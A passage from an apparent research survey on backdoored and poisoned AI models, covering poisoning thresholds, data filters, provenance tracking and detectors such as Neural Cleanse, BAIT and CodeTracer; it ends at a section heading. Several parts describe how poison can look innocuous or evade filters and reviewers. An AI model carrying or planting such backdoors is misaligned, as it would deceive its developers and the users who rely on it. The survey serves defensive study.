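| One-layer random ReLU network | The random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | Planted cliques are hard to find |
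| Deep network with a fixed random first layer | The random numbers for that layer | Weights | None |

### Recent challenges to the assumptions

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result doesn't necessarily undermine proofs that rely on hard problems. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the new algorithm is subexponential, not polynomial, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the result doesn't directly break existing encryption.

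The undetectability theorems assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and a subexponential algorithm can be far slower than that. For *n* = 10,000, a polynomial running time of *n*³ is 10¹² steps, while a subexponential running time of 2^√*n* is about 10³⁰. The refutation therefore does not contradict the assumptions in the table, though it shows that experts can be wrong about which problems are hard.

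A polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems would matter more. A cryptographer posted a draft of one in August 2026, other researchers responded with a theorem against the method, and the author revised the draft in October. The matter remains unsettled. If the algorithm works, the assumption behind the random Fourier features result is false, and an inspector with a large enough quantum computer might be able to find that backdoor. The signature result could still hold, because one-way functions don't have to be based on lattice problems.

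### Why the theorems don't cover poisoned data

In all four results, the person planting the backdoor builds the model or chooses the random numbers that go into it. Someone who poisons a web page only contributes a few training examples, which the developer can read. The developer still picks the architecture, draws the random numbers and runs the training.

The white-box results differ most clearly from data poisoning, because in them the training data has not been tampered with and an inspector who reads all of it learns nothing about the backdoor. In data poisoning, the training data contains the evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues judge, without proving it, that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable" in their sense, because existing statistical methods can pick out some poisoned examples.

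Later constructions cover more realistic models but do not close this gap. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the approach to pretrained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies a related approach to convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Neither relies on poisoned data. A 2024 construction does cover language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues object that it is far from practical and that even its "honest" models, which have no backdoor, must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

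*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned training example can be enough to plant a backdoor in some simple models, but leaves provably undetectable poisoning as an open problem.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason to think that poisoning is fundamentally weaker. Suppose a poisoner knows the rule for which inputs contain a trigger, and can convey it to the model only through the labels on *m* training examples. If the backdoor works, the trained model shows the target behaviour only on inputs that contain a trigger. The developer's training program has therefore learned to recognise triggers from *m* labelled examples, so a defender with *m* such examples can run the same program and learn the rule too.

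A poisoner can't use the labels to plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from examples, because the model would have to learn it from examples too. A secret key doesn't help the poisoner, since it can affect the weights only through the same labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models classified 86–94% of new sequences correctly, and the defender's models 85–93%. Under a harder rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sets of models classified about 50% of new sequences correctly, the same as guessing, although the backdoored models still classified 82–87% of their training sequences correctly.

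The theorem is less reassuring than its title suggests, because it is about reconstructing the trigger rule from thousands of correctly labelled triggered inputs, and anyone who has those already knows there is a backdoor. It also does not cover poisoners who tailor the inputs, as well as the labels, to a secret key.

Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find the triggers, using an existing method of trigger reconstruction. The trigger was a set of strings that had to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, mostly failed. Kaneko still gave the reconstruction method the sentence the backdoor would produce, which a real inspector usually wouldn't know.

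Some detectors also have conditional guarantees. *RPP (2026)* proves that its detector will catch a poisoned example if the size of the trigger, meaning the distance between the inputs with and without it, falls within a certain range. That definition suits a sticker on a photograph, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a topic or a situation. For data poisoning in general, nobody has proved either that detection must fail or that it must succeed.

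### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove even an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands without first checking them for germs. The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo *N* (so that results wrap around, as on a clock) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u* and use P to calculate *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, and then the sum of the two results, in which *u* cancels out. Each attempt uses P three times, so it fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs were faulty.

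The same idea works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. To estimate the correct answer for a suspicious input *x\**, the defender chooses two random points on a straight line with *x\**, queries the model at both, and uses the two answers to calculate the value at *x\**. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of a few bad answers. The attacker may have corrupted the answers at and near *x\**, but the defender never queries the model there. Each of the two points, taken alone, is an ordinary random input, and the model is accurate on most such inputs.

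This is an advantage over randomised smoothing, an older defence that averages the model's answers at points close to *x\**. An attacker can corrupt the answers at all of those points while hardly changing the model's average accuracy.

The method can amplify small errors in the model by a factor proportional to the number of input dimensions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce this amplification somewhat when the noise in the true labels is harmless. They also prove results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. All of these methods need only queries to the model, and the defender can check what they assume about it by measuring its average accuracy on a small sample.

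The defender has to assume that the right answers follow a simple pattern. This may be reasonable for some forecasts based on a table of numbers, but nobody has shown anything like it for writing code or answering questions in English. For language models, the result is therefore a promising idea but not yet a defence.

### Catching the trigger in use

A defender could also run the model and try to flag the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a clean function *f* and then receives a randomly chosen trigger *x\**. The attacker replaces *f* with a function *f\** that gives a different answer on *x\** but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to say which.

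If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way, which is three for straight lines dividing a plane. If the attacker changes a fraction ε of inputs, the defender's best chance is 1 minus a quantity proportional to *d*ε, or one half if that is larger. With *d* = 1,000, an attacker who changes one input in a million will almost certainly be caught, but one who changes one in a thousand may not be.

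The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspect function. The defender runs the function on a random sample small enough that it probably includes no altered inputs, and uses the results to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

Defending against a backdoor can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the model belongs to an efficiently learnable class of functions. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, an even quicker method is to count the branches the input passes through. An unusually long path suggests that somebody has added a special case for that input.

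If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits a scrambled version came from. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so the same limit applies to any defence meant to work for every possible network. But Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction used in their proof.

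The positive results are hard to apply to poisoned data mainly because they assume the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a real poisoner picks it. Christiano and colleagues required a random trigger because defence would otherwise be impossible. An attacker who could pick the trigger could make the clean function look altered and the altered one look clean.

Their defender also has less information than a developer, since it sees only the finished function and not how somebody made it. In the proof about circuits, a defender that had the original secret key could easily spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might similarly be enough to find a trigger hidden in the finished model.

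## Searching the training data for poisoned examples

A developer who keeps the training data can search it for poisoned examples instead of inferring their presence from the finished model. The search is hard mainly because a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a pretraining dataset may contain billions.

### How many documents are enough

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that a poisoner controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, the length of a few thousand books.

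Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

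The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This is a crude target behaviour, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. The measure is perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the *i*-th token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

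The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The poisoned examples made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not noticeably weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the extra clean text.

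They call the required number of poisoned examples "near-constant" and not constant, which is the right qualification because they tried only three amounts. The minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and their tests could have missed a change with model size within that range, though a 20-fold increase would have been obvious.

Their smaller experiments gave similar results. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Increasing the size of a fine-tuning dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference. In the formulas they fitted to those results, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given attack success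 rate grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the dataset. Log log *n* rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 as *n* goes from 1,000 to 100,000. They caution that other formulas might fit about as well.

Souly and colleagues did not test models with more than 13 billion weights, or more complicated target behaviours, such as writing subtly insecure code, which might take more examples to learn. They also did not establish whether such backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a commercial assistant. In small tests, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, 50 to 100 corrective examples weakened it greatly, and in Pythia similar training almost removed it. But those examples targeted the backdoor's exact behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know that behaviour can't choose corrective examples so precisely.

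Later evidence on how well poison survives fine-tuning is mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that a backdoor from pretraining data can survive clean fine-tuning in models of up to 4 billion weights, and that it survives more strongly in larger ones. The effect was very weak at the lowest dose, which was tested in only one run. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied planted preferences, which need no trigger, and found the opposite trend. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Whether larger models retain poison better may therefore depend on what the poison teaches them.

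### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset contains a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The results are:

- clean documents flagged: 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000
- poisoned documents flagged: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248
- poisoned documents left: 0.01 × 250 = 2.5

The developer can delete everything the filter flags, a thousandth of the dataset, without knowing which of the deleted documents were poisoned. That leaves two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

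Finding out whether anyone attacked the dataset is much harder. Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned, and reading them all at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A developer could stop an attack this way without learning that it happened.

The filter is less effective against an attacker who can submit many more poisoned documents. If it catches a share *t* of them, an attacker who needs *K* to get through has to submit *K*/(1 − *t*).

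| Share of poison caught | Left from 250 poisoned documents | Submissions needed for 250 to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.25 | 250,000 |

Even 25,000 documents are only 0.0025% of a billion. For comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. But a larger attack is easier to notice, because a rare phrase that appears in 25,000 documents stands out more than one that appears in 250.

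The arithmetic also assumes that the filter catches or misses each poisoned document independently. One attacker's documents probably resemble each other, so a filter that catches one is likely to catch most of the others, but it may also miss them all. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents on average across many kinds of attack could still miss every document from one kind in a hundred.

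Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens, are enough for a backdoor. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is 0.00029% of the dataset.

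The hypothetical model has 385 times as many weights as the largest one Souly and colleagues trained, and nobody has shown that the number of documents needed stays constant over that range. The calculation also applies a result about gibberish to backdoors in general. The assumed document length matters less. With the 1,680 tokens per document that Souly and colleagues report, the attacker would need 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne also set the false positive rate to zero, but note that a real filter would discard a good deal of useful text. At a rate of 0.1%, it would discard 100 billion tokens.

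A developer can measure a filter's catch rate by planting known poisoned examples, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. If the filter catches 300 out of 300 planted examples, it probably misses fewer than 1% of examples of that kind, because a filter that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test doesn't measure how well the filter catches kinds of poison that the developer didn't think to plant.

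Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping the filter's design secret and dividing the work among separate teams, so that an attacker can't practise against it. They concede that this slows the work and may produce worse filters. Souly and colleagues see an advantage for the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the developer can inspect them afterwards with whatever methods are then available.

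### Looking for outliers

Researchers searched for poison in the internal activity of image classifiers well before they worried about large language models. Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, rely on a backdoored network giving two pictures the same label for different reasons. The network with the yellow-square backdoor recognizes an ordinary speed-limit sign by its normal features, but it labels a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign because of the sticker. The activity in the network's later layers often differs between the two cases.

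Activation clustering works as follows:

1. The developer trains a model on the suspect data.
2. A program runs every training example through the model and records the activity of a late layer as a list of numbers.
3. For each label in turn, a clustering program splits the examples into two groups with similar activity.
4. If one group is much smaller than the other, the developer inspects it as possible poison.

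Spectral signatures use the same lists of numbers but give each example a score. Take all the examples with one label. Let *r*ᵢ be the list for example *i*, let *r̄* be the average list, and let *v* be the direction in which the examples vary most. The score is

*s*ᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)·*v*)².

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again. Suppose that along *v*, 95 clean examples lie at 0 and 5 poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean example scores 0.25 and each poisoned one 90.25.

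This works only if the poisoned examples add enough variance to affect which direction varies most. If they make up a share ε of the data and lie at a distance *d* from the honest examples, they add ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the variance in that direction. In the example, that is 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75. If the honest examples vary more than this in some other direction, *v* may point that way, and the scores may be useless for finding the poison. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion and the same distance, the added variance is only 0.000025, and ordinary differences between texts would add far more.

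Pretraining text also has no labels to sort it by, and the developer has to pay for a training run before the search can begin. These methods therefore suit a small labelled dataset much better than a crawl of the web, but they can fail on small datasets too. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried two clustering methods on fine-tuning data for a code-completion model, and the methods missed 55% to 91% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack.

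### Language models as reviewers

A simpler test compares word frequencies. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a filter that divides each word's frequency in the suspect dataset by its frequency in a reference dataset, and flags examples containing words with unusually high ratios. On an ordinary backdoor dataset with a rare trigger word, this filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. A trigger made of common words would stand out less.

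Draganov and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, as a reviewer. It read 1,000 examples and listed any suspicious themes, then went through the dataset and removed the examples that matched them. Reading many examples at once helps because a theme may look suspicious only when it recurs. This reviewer also caught every poisoned example in the ordinary backdoor dataset. It flagged 6% of the unpoisoned examples as well, although these were objectionable in their own right.

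On a separate clean dataset, the reviewer wrongly flagged 7.8% of the examples. At that rate, a developer would lose about 4,000 examples from a fine-tuning set of 52,000, which they might accept, but 78 million documents from a dataset of a billion.

Reviewers do better when they know what to look for. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two earlier attacks that hid information in harmless-looking answers, and gave GPT-5 a full description of the method. For each attack, GPT-5 removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones. But in Gao and colleagues' tests on code, a language model given no report of a bad output missed between 62% and 89% of the poisoned files.

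Still, a reviewer can be useful without finding every poisoned example, because a developer needs only a few clear cases to know that something is wrong. In the secret-loyalty experiment, a model that rated samples of the training set found some clear cases.

### Poison that looks innocuous

All of these methods assume that something about a poisoned example looks wrong. Three lines of research show that poisoned examples can look normal. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs that have no visible connection to the trait. With inductive backdoors, a model infers both the trigger and the target behaviour by generalising, so neither has to appear in the data. Phantom Transfer shifts a model's attitude towards a person, country or religion through examples that seem to teach only brevity.

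On Phantom Transfer data, word counts and language-model reviewers flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they wrongly flag in clean data, even when the language model had a full description of the attack. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did not stop the attack either. However, Draganov and colleagues applied those two methods to numerical summaries from a separate text-encoding model rather than to the internal activity of the model they were training, which is not quite how the methods were meant to be used.

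Banerjee and Aarne say that subliminal learning works only when both models derive from the same base model. Phantom Transfer carries over between model families, but its strength varies a lot and is hard to predict. Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, its strength also depends on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 in 10,000. Most of the Phantom Transfer experiments used fully poisoned datasets, and in the version with a trigger, half of the examples were poisoned. Someone who can add a few hundred pages to a web crawl would fall far short of that share, but a supplier of fine-tuning data might reach it.

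The tests covered attitudes and short answers, not a skill such as writing insecure code. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they didn't run a formal test with human reviewers.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting any of the three. That now looks a little too pessimistic for inductive backdoors. Draganov and colleagues gave their reviewer a description of the attack and two datasets from the paper that introduced inductive backdoors, and the reviewer caught every poisoned example. A real defender would not have the description, but the result shows that the datasets contained evidence of the poisoning.

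There may be a usable signal in Phantom Transfer data as well. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on samples of the poison to sort examples into five classes, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. This is far too weak for cleaning a dataset, and filtering with it stopped only one of the four attacks. But weak signals add up. Over 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is only

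√(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000) = 0.004,

or 0.4 percentage points, so a score of 30% could hardly be luck. In principle, then, a defender might recognise that a dataset is poisoned without being able to say which examples are. The catch is that the classifier learned from labelled samples of the poison, which a real defender would not have.

### Provenance records

A provenance record doesn't depend on what an example looks like. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers store each web document's address and collection time, and the name of the model that produced each synthetic example. Outside suppliers would have to document who had handled their data. Developers would also log every filter and change they applied. At 500 bytes per document, records for a billion documents take 500 gigabytes, which is affordable to store.

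Such a record is most useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose an investigator finds a few poisoned documents and uses the record to trace them to a group of websites that supplied 100,000 documents. If all 250 poisoned documents came from those sites, running the filter from the earlier example on just those 100,000 would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 100 clean ones. About seven in ten flagged documents would be poisoned, compared with one in 4,000 for the whole dataset. A person could read all the flagged documents in a day.

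Records of synthetic data matter because of subliminal learning. Banerjee and Aarne advise particular caution with text generated by the model being trained, since a hidden trait passes most easily between closely related models. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) gives similar advice about any data that appears midway through training. It also considers an employee or intruder who slips in unrecorded examples. A record of only the official dataset wouldn't help, so the developer needs a tamper-proof record of what the training program actually read.

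In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought, a research organisation, considers such tracking one of three basic protections, along with audits of the finished model and safeguards against somebody replacing its weights. The note's author suspects that the leading AI companies currently do only the audits, but guesses that they will more likely than not track all their data by the time poisoning could be catastrophic. One proposed experiment would test whether defenders can win at all without complete records. If they can't, companies would need to start building tracking systems well in advance.

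Even a complete record of where text from the open web came from may end at an anonymous page. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests giving such text less weight, which would make poisoning harder but would also narrow the dataset.

### Tracing a bad output back to its source

Sometimes an investigation starts with a user's report that the model wrote something harmful. Ideally, investigators would find the examples responsible by removing each training example in turn, retraining the model and checking whether the harmful output disappears. With 80,000 examples, that means 80,000 training runs. Approximate methods avoid retraining by using gradients, the adjustments that training made in response to each example, but Gao and colleagues point out that developers of large models generally don't keep the gradients.

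Their own method, CodeTracer, needs only the fine-tuning data and the reported output, together with the prompt that led to it. It has three stages:

1. A language model reads the output and writes a structured description of what is unsafe about it, called a fingerprint. This covers the type of flaw, the general form of the unsafe code and other ways of writing the same thing.
2. A search program compares the unsafe code with every file in the fine-tuning data and keeps the 500 most similar files.
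3. The language model compares each of the 500 with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

For the search, a separate model called an encoder turns each piece of code into a list of numbers, so that code with a similar function gets similar numbers. The program splits each file *d* into its functions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and scores the file by its closest match to the unsafe code *c*:

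*H*(*c*, *d*) = maxᵢ sim(*f*(*c*), *f*(*d*ᵢ)).

Here *f* is the encoder and sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Taking the maximum prevents harmless code from hiding a harmful function. If one function in a file of ten has a similarity of 0.9 and the others each have 0.1, the average is 0.18, but the file's score is 0.9.

Gao and colleagues mixed poisoned files, usually 20, into 80,000 clean Python files and fine-tuned a code-completion model on them. They repeated this for eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, such as turning off the check that a web connection is genuine. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it flagged reduced the attack success rate from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

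Without the fingerprint, CodeTracer missed between 31% and 51% of the poisoned files in the tests on one kind of insecure code. The method remained effective with 8 million clean files, and against attackers who knew how it worked and tried to evade it.

CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files, a false positive rate of less than 0.1%. This rate overstates its accuracy, because most of the clean files never reached the language model in the last stage. The model wrongly flagged roughly 5% to 15% of the clean files that did. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, most of the flagged files were clean. Losing a few dozen clean files hardly matters to a developer cleaning up a dataset, but these errors are a serious problem if a flag is used to accuse whoever contributed the file.

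Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the three kinds of insecure code are common in legitimate programs. The false positive rate is therefore informative only if the clean files included enough such code. The article also notes that the same language model wrote the fingerprints and judged the candidates, and that some of the methods used for comparison came from the same research group. Gao and colleagues did repeat some of their tests with other language models, including one from Meta, and the miss rates stayed at 4% or below.

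Banerjee and Aarne listed finding the poisoned examples behind a known bad behaviour as an open problem, but considered it more tractable than filtering in general. CodeTracer is good evidence that it is more tractable, at least for fine-tuning data and for insecure code that looks like the code the model learned it from. Gao and colleagues assume that the pretrained model is clean, so their tests don't cover poisoned data from the open web. They also assume that reports are honest. An attacker could invent reports to get good data deleted, so they suggest having a person screen them.

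Somebody also has to notice the bad output, which may not happen until long after the model has been put into use. CodeTracer then searches for training files that resemble that output, which may not be the files that caused it. If the harmful behaviour came from examples that look nothing like it, as in Phantom Transfer, the search would return 500 files unrelated to the attack.

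## Detectors that examine the trained model

People who download a model from a public website usually get its weights without the training data, so they can't search for poisoned examples and have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Researchers have built several kinds of detector for this. Each one measures a side effect of learning a backdoor, but some backdoored models may lack that side effect and some clean models may have it.

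### The smallest trigger for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, treated a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a network classify pictures of all kinds as speed-limit signs normally takes a large change to the pictures, but a few yellow pixels are enough if the network has the yellow-square backdoor. An inspector can therefore find, for each class, the smallest change that makes the network put pictures from every other class into it. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

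The change consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask *m*, which determines how far the pattern covers the picture at that pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A picture *x* becomes

*x′* = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ.

For each class *y*, a program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

L(*y*, *f*(*x′*)) + λ|*m*|

over a set of clean pictures. Here *f*(*x′*) is the network's answer, L is small when that answer is *y*, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels it covers. The program adjusts λ as it goes so that more than 99% of the pictures end up in class *y*.

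This gives one mask size per class, and the inspector then looks for an outlier. Wang and colleagues take the median size and calculate how far each class lies from it. The median of those distances, known as the MAD, measures the ordinary spread. The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its mask is unusually small. Suppose the masks for seven classes cover 12, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 95 and the MAD is 10, so the class with the 12-pixel mask has an index of 83/14.8, or 5.6. The next smallest has an index of 1.0.

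Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on clean versions of the same networks. Every backdoored network had an index above 3, and every clean one was below 2. In the four networks poisoned with the *BadNets* method, the reconstructed trigger was in the same place as the real one. In the other two, which were backdoored with a different attack, the reconstructed trigger was in another part of the picture and less than a sixth of the size of the real one, but it still worked. So the method finds an input that activates the backdoor, but not necessarily the one the attacker chose.

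It was less precise about individual classes. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. Clean networks can also contain shortcuts. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao (2022) describes a person who wears the same unusual glasses in all their photographs in a clean dataset. The network can then mistake other people who wear them for that person. A detector that only measures the size of the trigger can't distinguish this natural trojan from a planted backdoor.

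### From picture classes to text

Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every class. For the network that distinguishes 1,283 people, this took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Abandoning unpromising searches early cut the total to 1.3 hours. A language model has no list of classes to search, because the target behaviour could be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible targets of seven tokens, or about 3 × 10³¹ (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *BAIT*).

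Finding a trigger is harder in a language model than in an image model, even when the inspector knows the target output. A program can make a pixel slightly yellower and measure whether that helps, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The trigger must also work with many different prompts and produce every token of the target in order, so one early mistake can make the rest wrong. When Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the target together in a poisoned model with 7 billion weights, none of the four search algorithms they used converged.

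They also adapted five existing detectors to language models. The detectors' average ROC-AUC was only 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

Ordinary word associations also make triggers harder to find. A model that rates film reviews should answer "positive" more often when a review contains "magnificent". A search for short texts that produce the answer "positive" will find many words like this before it finds a trigger.

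### Reconstructing the target behaviour

BAIT reconstructs the backdoor's target text without looking for the trigger. Language models choose each token based on the ones before it, so a model trained many times on the same target text learns which token follows which in that text. Shen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if a tester adds the target's first token to an ordinary prompt, a backdoored model gives the rest of the target a high probability even without the trigger.

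The tester doesn't know the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary, adding each to about 20 ordinary prompts. For a candidate text *a*₁ … *a*ₜ, it computes the average probability of each possible next token *v*,

(1/20) Σ *p*(*v* | *x*ᵢ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ),

where the *x*ᵢ are the prompts, and extends the text with the likeliest tokens. After the word "Click", a clean model's continuation depends on whether the prompt was about national parks or cooking. A backdoored model may continue with the same web address every time. The search begins with 32,000 tokens instead of 10³¹ complete texts, which makes it feasible.

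BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. On 153 models it reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, and came first in one round of the TrojAI competition. Its main limitation is that it is designed for backdoors that produce the same target text every time. A model that writes insecure code in response to a trigger produces different code for each request, so there may be no single text for BAIT to reconstruct.

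*ICLScan* (2025) needs only ordinary queries. It relies on the finding that a model with one backdoor easily picks up another. The tester writes a prompt with examples in which an invented trigger leads to the target behaviour, then adds that trigger to a new request. If the model shows the target behaviour often enough, the tester concludes that it already had a backdoor. The paper reports near-perfect detection, but the tester has to know which behaviour to put in the examples.

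Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, apply the same idea to training. They prepare examples of an artificial backdoor and measure the loss, meaning the gap between a model's answers and the desired ones, for both the suspect model and a clean one. They flag the suspect if

L_clean − L_suspect > τ,

where τ is a threshold. In other words, the suspect already does better on a backdoor that nobody has taught it. They describe their method as "knowledge-free" because it needs no information about the real trigger or target. It does need a clean reference model. Their headline result, an attack success rate of about 1% after treatment, is about removing backdoors and doesn't tell us how reliably the test finds them.

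### Patterns in the weights

Some detectors use only the model's weights. Researchers train many models, some with backdoors and some without, and train a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that this requires a large set of labelled models. That may be practical for small image networks, but hardly for language models with billions of weights. The classifier also learns from backdoors its makers planted, so high accuracy on those is weak evidence that it would detect a backdoor someone else planted in a different way.

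Weights are easier to interpret if an earlier version of the model is available. Many public models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base model, and subtracting the base model's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. For one matrix of weights *W*, the difference is

Δ*W* = *W*_suspect − *W*_base = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

This sum, called the singular value decomposition, splits the change into separate effects, strongest first. Each *v*ᵢ is a pattern of internal activity that sets off an effect, *u*ᵢ is what the effect adds to the model's activity, and σᵢ is the effect's strength. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond strongly to a trigger, one of the largest effects may come from the backdoor.

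The *Watch the Weights* method uses these effects to monitor requests. It records how closely the model's activity matches each *u*ᵢ on harmless requests, then flags later requests whose match falls outside the normal range. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false positive rate below 1%. On a busy service, a rate that low could still mean thousands of false alarms a day.

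### Comparing a model with its base model

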